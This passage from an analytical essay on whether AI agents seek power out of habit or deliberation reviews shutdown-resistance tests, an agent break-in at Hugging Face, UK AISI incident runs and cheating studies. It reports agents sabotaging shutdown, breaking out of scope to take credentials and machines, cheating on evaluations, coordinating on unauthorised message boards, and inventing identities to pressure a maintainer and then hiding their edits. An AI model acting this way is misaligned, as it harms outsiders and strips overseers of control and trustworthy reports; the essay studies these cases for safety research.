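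The agents could also improve a much larger model. Claude Sonnet 5 worked for about 60 hours on an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8 and closed 65% of the gap with around 2,400 training examples. The released Opus 4.8, after Anthropic's full alignment training, reached 72%. Methods that made the model more aware of being tested did not qualify, which removes one way it could look better than it was.

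These results support the view that developers can greatly reduce an unwanted tendency when it is common enough to measure. They are weaker evidence about planners that hide their aims, because the study did not separate habit from calculation and most of its target models were probably too small to plan far ahead. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that there may be no test to train against when a failure is rare. A planner that acts on its aims once in 100,000 runs would therefore give the automated researchers almost nothing to work with.

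The automated researchers are also a possible weak point. Chen and colleagues found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. In 26 of those, the agent resubmitted the same method in the hope of a luckier score, and in others it disguised banned training data. The study reported no methods produced by cheating, but these agents were not trying very hard to avoid detection. An agent that wanted its successor to keep some aim would have more reason to hide what it was doing.

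Chen and colleagues did not test whether the improvements survive extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks. This is a serious gap in the case of the server agent. If the company trains away the agent's needless requests and then resumes training with a reward based only on finished jobs, it restores the conditions that produced the habit. The habit could then return even if the agent did nothing to protect it.

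## What AI agents did in tests and incidents of 2025 and 2026

By 2026, real AI agents had dodged shutdown, broken into another company's systems and invented people to win over a programmer, so researchers no longer had to rely on imaginary server agents. Whether such a case is power-seeking, and of which kind, depends on what power the agent gained or kept, whether it gave that power as a purpose in its recorded reasoning, whether it did the same on unrelated tasks, and whether it changed its behaviour when its instructions or payoffs changed. Repeating the behaviour on unrelated tasks would suggest a habit, and stopping when the power is no longer useful would suggest deliberation.

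### Breaking rules and gaining power

An agent can break rules to finish a task without seeking power. If the company tells the server agent not to touch the payroll logs and the agent deletes them to clear the disk, it breaks a rule but gains no new abilities. It could also gain a good deal of power without breaking any rule, by requesting administrator rights through the proper form and receiving them.

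Published rates of cheating include both acts that gain power and acts that don't. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) gives AI models simulated hacking challenges with a defined scope, and counts it as cheating when a model leaves that scope or does something the rules forbid. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that every model tested for this tried to cheat at least some of the time. The rate for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol was 12.6%, according to Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026). That is not a rate of power-seeking, because some of the cheating was looking up the solution online, which gains only an answer, while some was taking wider privileges on a machine that was not the target, which does gain power.

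AISI found no clear link between how capable a model was and how often it cheated, and concluded that training methods matter a great deal. This fits a learned tendency, as does the finding that models often wrote nothing about the cheating before they did it. But missing reasoning is weak evidence of habit, because some models, such as Claude Opus 4.7, control how much reasoning they write. Opus 4.7 rarely wrote any for these actions. In other cases, a model wrote about whether an action would be cheating and then took it anyway, which looks deliberate. All the tasks involved hacking, so the results don't show whether the same models overstep in other kinds of work.

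### The shutdown tests

Palisade Research, which studies risky behaviour in AI systems, tested one form of power-seeking: whether models would resist being switched off. The models worked through a series of simple questions, using a command to fetch each one. Partway through, they learned that the next use of the command would run a script to shut them down. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) counts a model as resisting if it still managed to answer later questions.

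In tests described in its 2025 post *Shutdown resistance in reasoning models*, Palisade varied the instructions it gave models about shutdown. In one version, it asked the model to "please allow yourself to be shut down" even if the task was unfinished. In a firmer version, it told the model that it must allow shutdown, and in the firmest it added that this "should take priority over literally any other instruction." Clearer instructions reduced resistance, but OpenAI's reasoning models often still resisted.

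Palisade later extended the tests to more than 100,000 trials on thirteen models. *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs* reports that several of them, including Grok 4, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, sometimes sabotaged the shutdown mechanism to finish the task, though the models differed greatly in how often they did so. They were less likely to obey the shutdown instruction when it was in the system prompt, which holds a developer's standing instructions to the model, than when it was in the user's message. This is odd because developers generally intend the system prompt to carry more weight.

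Researchers at Google DeepMind re-ran the shutdown test on Gemini 2.5 Pro and read its reasoning. In *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity*, they conclude that the model resisted in a misguided attempt to complete what it took to be its main goal. The resistance stopped when they stated in the prompt that allowing shutdown took priority.

Gemini's behaviour therefore looks deliberate, but only within the task. Staying on was a means of answering more questions, and the model stopped resisting when new wording made those questions less important. The change could also have been a habitual response to the wording, but the model's stated reasons make this less likely.

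The OpenAI models are harder to explain because some kept resisting shutdown after a similar clarification. They may have misjudged which instruction mattered more, or they may have acted out of habit. If it was habit, it is unclear whether they had learned to get past anything that stands between them and the next question or to stay switched on, because both would lead to the same behaviour when the shutdown always arrives before the task is finished. If a model resisted shutdown after its last answer, that would be better evidence of a tendency to preserve itself.

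*Revisiting the shutdown problem* argues that most of the results for twelve of the thirteen models might well be evidence against widespread shutdown resistance. It accepts that some leading systems resist in some situations, but questions whether this is enough reason to expect future systems to resist when doing so would lead to an existential catastrophe. The doubt seems reasonable, since answering two more questions gives a model very little reason to cause such a catastrophe.

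### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent has to break into a target program through one particular flaw. Many of the agents had targets that could not be broken into that way. Some found a way to exchange messages, although OpenAI had meant to isolate them from each other, and hundreds went on to break into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. About 95% of the agents involved were copies of an internal research model, and the rest were GPT-5.6 Sol.

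Two staff members of METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, and Redwood Research's chief scientist investigated the attack. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), says that about 1,200 agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them took part in the attack. The agents gained a lot of power, including private data, other people's credentials and control of some of Hugging Face's machines. By July 13 they also had administrator rights over OpenAI's own store of software packages.

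According to their recorded reasoning, the agents attacked Hugging Face mostly to find out how their tasks were scored. They had worked out the secret answers within hours, but they believed that an automated scorer would read the record of each attempt and fail any agent that had not used the intended flaw. In fact no scorer read the records, and the agents could have passed by submitting the answers they had. If their motive was what it appears to be, correcting this false belief would have removed most of the reason for the attack. An attack driven by a habit of collecting access would not have depended on that belief.

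Wijk and colleagues had an AI model tag the reasons given by 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. An agent could have several:

- 97 wanted information about the scorer or access to it.
- 89 wanted a solution, or records of other attempts.
- 66 showed a broader interest in shared infrastructure or credentials.
- 44 were exploring opportunistically.
- 21 wanted to help other agents.

GPT-5.6 Sol tagged the main motive as understanding the scorer for around 60 of them and as finding solutions or records for roughly 30. The model had taken part in the incident and often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about. Wijk and colleagues did not check its tags closely.

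The 66 agents with a broader interest are the best candidates for reflexive power-seeking. Agents often had no clear idea how the attack would help them and hoped to find something useful. Many joined an existing line of work without much deliberation. One agent found credentials for a cloud computing service, noted that nobody on the message board had ruled out using them, and so considered itself free to see what they gave access to. This resembles Turner's picture of taking a little extra, just in case. But a planner facing an impossible task also has good reason to explore widely, because it can't know in advance what will help.

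Much of the work was clearly planned. A coordinating agent handed out hundreds of assignments, and other agents divided the attack among themselves. The coordinator hoped that Hugging Face's systems were connected to the programs the agents had to break into. When the agents it had assigned found no connection, it seemed to lose interest in the attack. This is how a deliberate agent would behave in a devaluation test, once the power no longer looked useful.

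Some agents also volunteered for experiments that would probably end their own runs or ruin their tasks, so that the others could learn from the result. Other agents sometimes pressed them hard to do it. One volunteer had a very large budget left but believed it had already disqualified itself, and concluded, "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational." An agent with a strong drive to keep running should have been harder to persuade. Others hesitated, and one called off its own experiment because the experiment might have kept it from passing.

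The agents also did not always fight to keep the access they had gained. When Hugging Face cut it off, one agent considered making a new credential, found that it couldn't and decided to wait. Another assumed the service was overloaded. A third posted on the message board that its credential no longer worked. By then most of the agents, including the attack's main coordinators, had stopped running, probably because an outside process ended them. It is therefore unknown how the coordinators would have reacted to losing their access.

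Whether the behaviour would recur on unrelated tasks is also largely unknown, because Wijk and colleagues had agreed not to examine whether it was part of a broader pattern. OpenAI has said that agents used unauthorised message boards in training from May onwards. After it erased one board on July 6, agents in the new experiments were exchanging messages again by July 8. If agents that used a board in training succeeded more often, the reward would have strengthened the tendency to use one. One researcher also noted that OpenAI had trained agents to collaborate in certain cases. The agents may therefore have learned a habit of cooperating with other agents, which can give them a great deal of power even if they do not habitually seek power.

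Many of the agents recognised that the attack was out of scope, but this rarely stopped them. One gave its reason for continuing as "task impossible, peers doing it." But one agent refused to take part, and another vetoed a proposal to email a real person for access. The agent that had proposed the email accepted the veto, so instructions from other agents could restrain the behaviour at least occasionally.

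### The UK institute's runs and simulation

Later that month, AISI found that agents in its own tests had acted against real people and organisations. It had run a hacking challenge 122 times with seven models, deliberately giving them internet access and switching off the developers' filters against dangerous hacking. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) counts 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of the runs.

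Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions, spread over nine of its 43 runs (about 21%). GPT-5.6 Sol took 2, both in one of its 35 runs (about 3%). The other five models took none in a combined 44 runs. The runs were not independent, though, because one agent left behind accounts and instructions that later agents found and used.

In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project. It researched the project's maintainers, invented several identities and used them to press one maintainer to approve the code. When someone challenged it, it edited its earlier activity to look harmless. The maintainer rejected the code, and AISI has found no resulting harm.

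This was clearly deliberate, because the agent adjusted its deception as people responded, which no single trigger could explain. It was also power-seeking, because the agent tried to gain influence over a person and access to other people's computers. But according to AISI, its purpose was to solve the challenge. OpenAI similarly describes Sol's two actions as attempts to find a way into the simulated network and retrieve the hidden answer. None of the agents tried to break out of the test environment or attack AISI's systems, which agents that collected access wherever they could might be expected to do.

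In some runs, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to believe that the challenge had no permitted solution. This doesn't fully explain the behaviour, because some agents acted the same way when they had the instructions they needed. No one had told the agents not to use the internet against outsiders or not to deceive people. AISI can't yet say how far the agents understood that their targets were real. An agent that thought it was in a fictional exercise would still have been planning to gain power, but its behaviour would be weaker evidence of what it would do to real people.

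In September 2026, AISI published a simulation in which GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks more often than earlier OpenAI models. OpenAI got a contrasting result from an evaluation it built after the Hugging Face incident, which tested whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task would go beyond its permitted target. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that Sol, without its usual safeguards, did so in 48% of cases and Astra in none.

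Both results could be right. OpenAI based its test on one incident, and retraining tends to change behaviour mostly in situations like those it covers. Astra may have learned to respect the boundary only in situations that resemble the ExploitGym tasks. It may also have recognised that OpenAI was testing it. In a later clarification to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI says that a lack of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings, and it lists awareness of being tested as one limitation. Neither result shows whether the agents were acting from habit or from a plan.

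### Taking more access than a task needs

The most direct evidence of reflexive power-seeking would be an agent that regularly takes more access than its ordinary tasks require, for no stated purpose. Yang and colleagues' tests of tool choice come closest to showing this. Unlike the hacking incidents, the tests covered fields as different as healthcare, media and cloud infrastructure, and did not involve impossible tasks. Models overreached in all of these fields, though at very different rates.

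Even these tests don't measure whether an agent would accumulate power, which is an important part of power-seeking. Each task starts afresh, so the tests can measure how often an agent chooses a stronger tool, but not whether it would keep that tool after the job is done.

Developers have begun to report on excess access too. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes Astra as significantly less likely than Sol to take harmful actions in realistic browsing and office settings. Its examples of harm are excessive access, unauthorised transactions, lost data and getting around controls. It doesn't give a separate rate for access, so most of the improvement could be in the other kinds of harm. In a simulation of more than 54,000 of OpenAI's internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol, but the flagged misbehaviour need not involve power.

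### The cases compared

The four questions have clearer answers for some cases than for others.

| Case | What power did the agent gain or keep? | Did its reasoning give power as a purpose? | Did it recur on unrelated tasks? | Did it change with instructions or payoffs? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Palisade's shutdown tests | Staying on to answer more questions | For Gemini 2.5 Pro, only as a means of finishing the task | Unknown; several models did it on simple questions | Yes; resistance vanished in Gemini but not in some OpenAI models |
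| Hugging Face break-in | Data, credentials and control of machines | Mostly as a means of learning about the scorer; 66 of 100 agents showed a broader interest | Unknown; all the tasks involved hacking | Partly; the coordinator lost interest when the attack stopped looking useful |
| AISI's 122 runs | Accounts under false names; attempted influence and access | As a means of solving the challenge | Unknown | Unknown; some agents did it even with the instructions they needed |
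| AISI's simulation of Astra | None outside the simulation | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| AISI's cheating study | Sometimes wider privileges, sometimes none | Often no reasoning about the action | Unknown beyond hacking tasks | Not tested |
| Yang and colleagues' tool choices | Use of a stronger tool than necessary | Unknown | Yes, at different rates | In a related study, labels showing each tool's privilege reduced it |

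The attack with invented identities and the organised parts of the Hugging Face break-in were deliberate, and Gemini's resistance to shutdown probably was too. In each case the agent sought power to complete its current task. None of these cases shows an aim that lasts from one task to the next, which most accounts of takeover require. But agents can do serious harm without such an aim. A task lasting several days and a false belief about the scorer were enough to lead hundreds of agents to break into another company's servers.

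Agents could well have been acting out of habit when they used powerful tools they didn't need or readily picked up credentials that might be useful. Some of the cheating that models did without comment might also have been habitual, though not all of it gained them power. Less is known about motive in these cases than in the more dramatic ones, partly because investigators have more reason to read the transcripts of a break-in than those of an agent that finished its job with the wrong tool.

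### Turner's two predictions

Turner predicted that AI agents would be easier to steer towards power than towards other goals, and that they would seek power in unfamiliar settings without a larger plan to gain it. He expected this to hold for systems built within three years.

None of these cases tests the first prediction, because nobody pushed the same agent equally hard towards power and towards some other goal. The agents in the Hugging Face incident seem to have been easy to steer in general, including towards giving power up, so their joining the attack doesn't clearly support the prediction. More than 90% of the 533 agents active on the message board while the attack was growing soon joined in, but agents on the same board also persuaded each other to end their own runs, wait their turn and drop a plan to email someone. Gemini was also easy to steer away from resisting shutdown with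 a clearer prompt.

The second prediction fits the evidence better. The agents that broke into Hugging Face took much more access than they had a specific use for, and their larger plan was to pass a test rather than to gain power. Yang and colleagues' models also overreached without any apparent plan. It is less certain that the settings were unfamiliar, because agents had already used message boards in training and developers routinely train agents to choose between tools.

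Gwern's objection still applies, because he expected the same behaviour from any flexible agent. The coordinator's loss of interest fits his account better than Turner's, but the coordinator was only one agent, and it had other projects to run by then.
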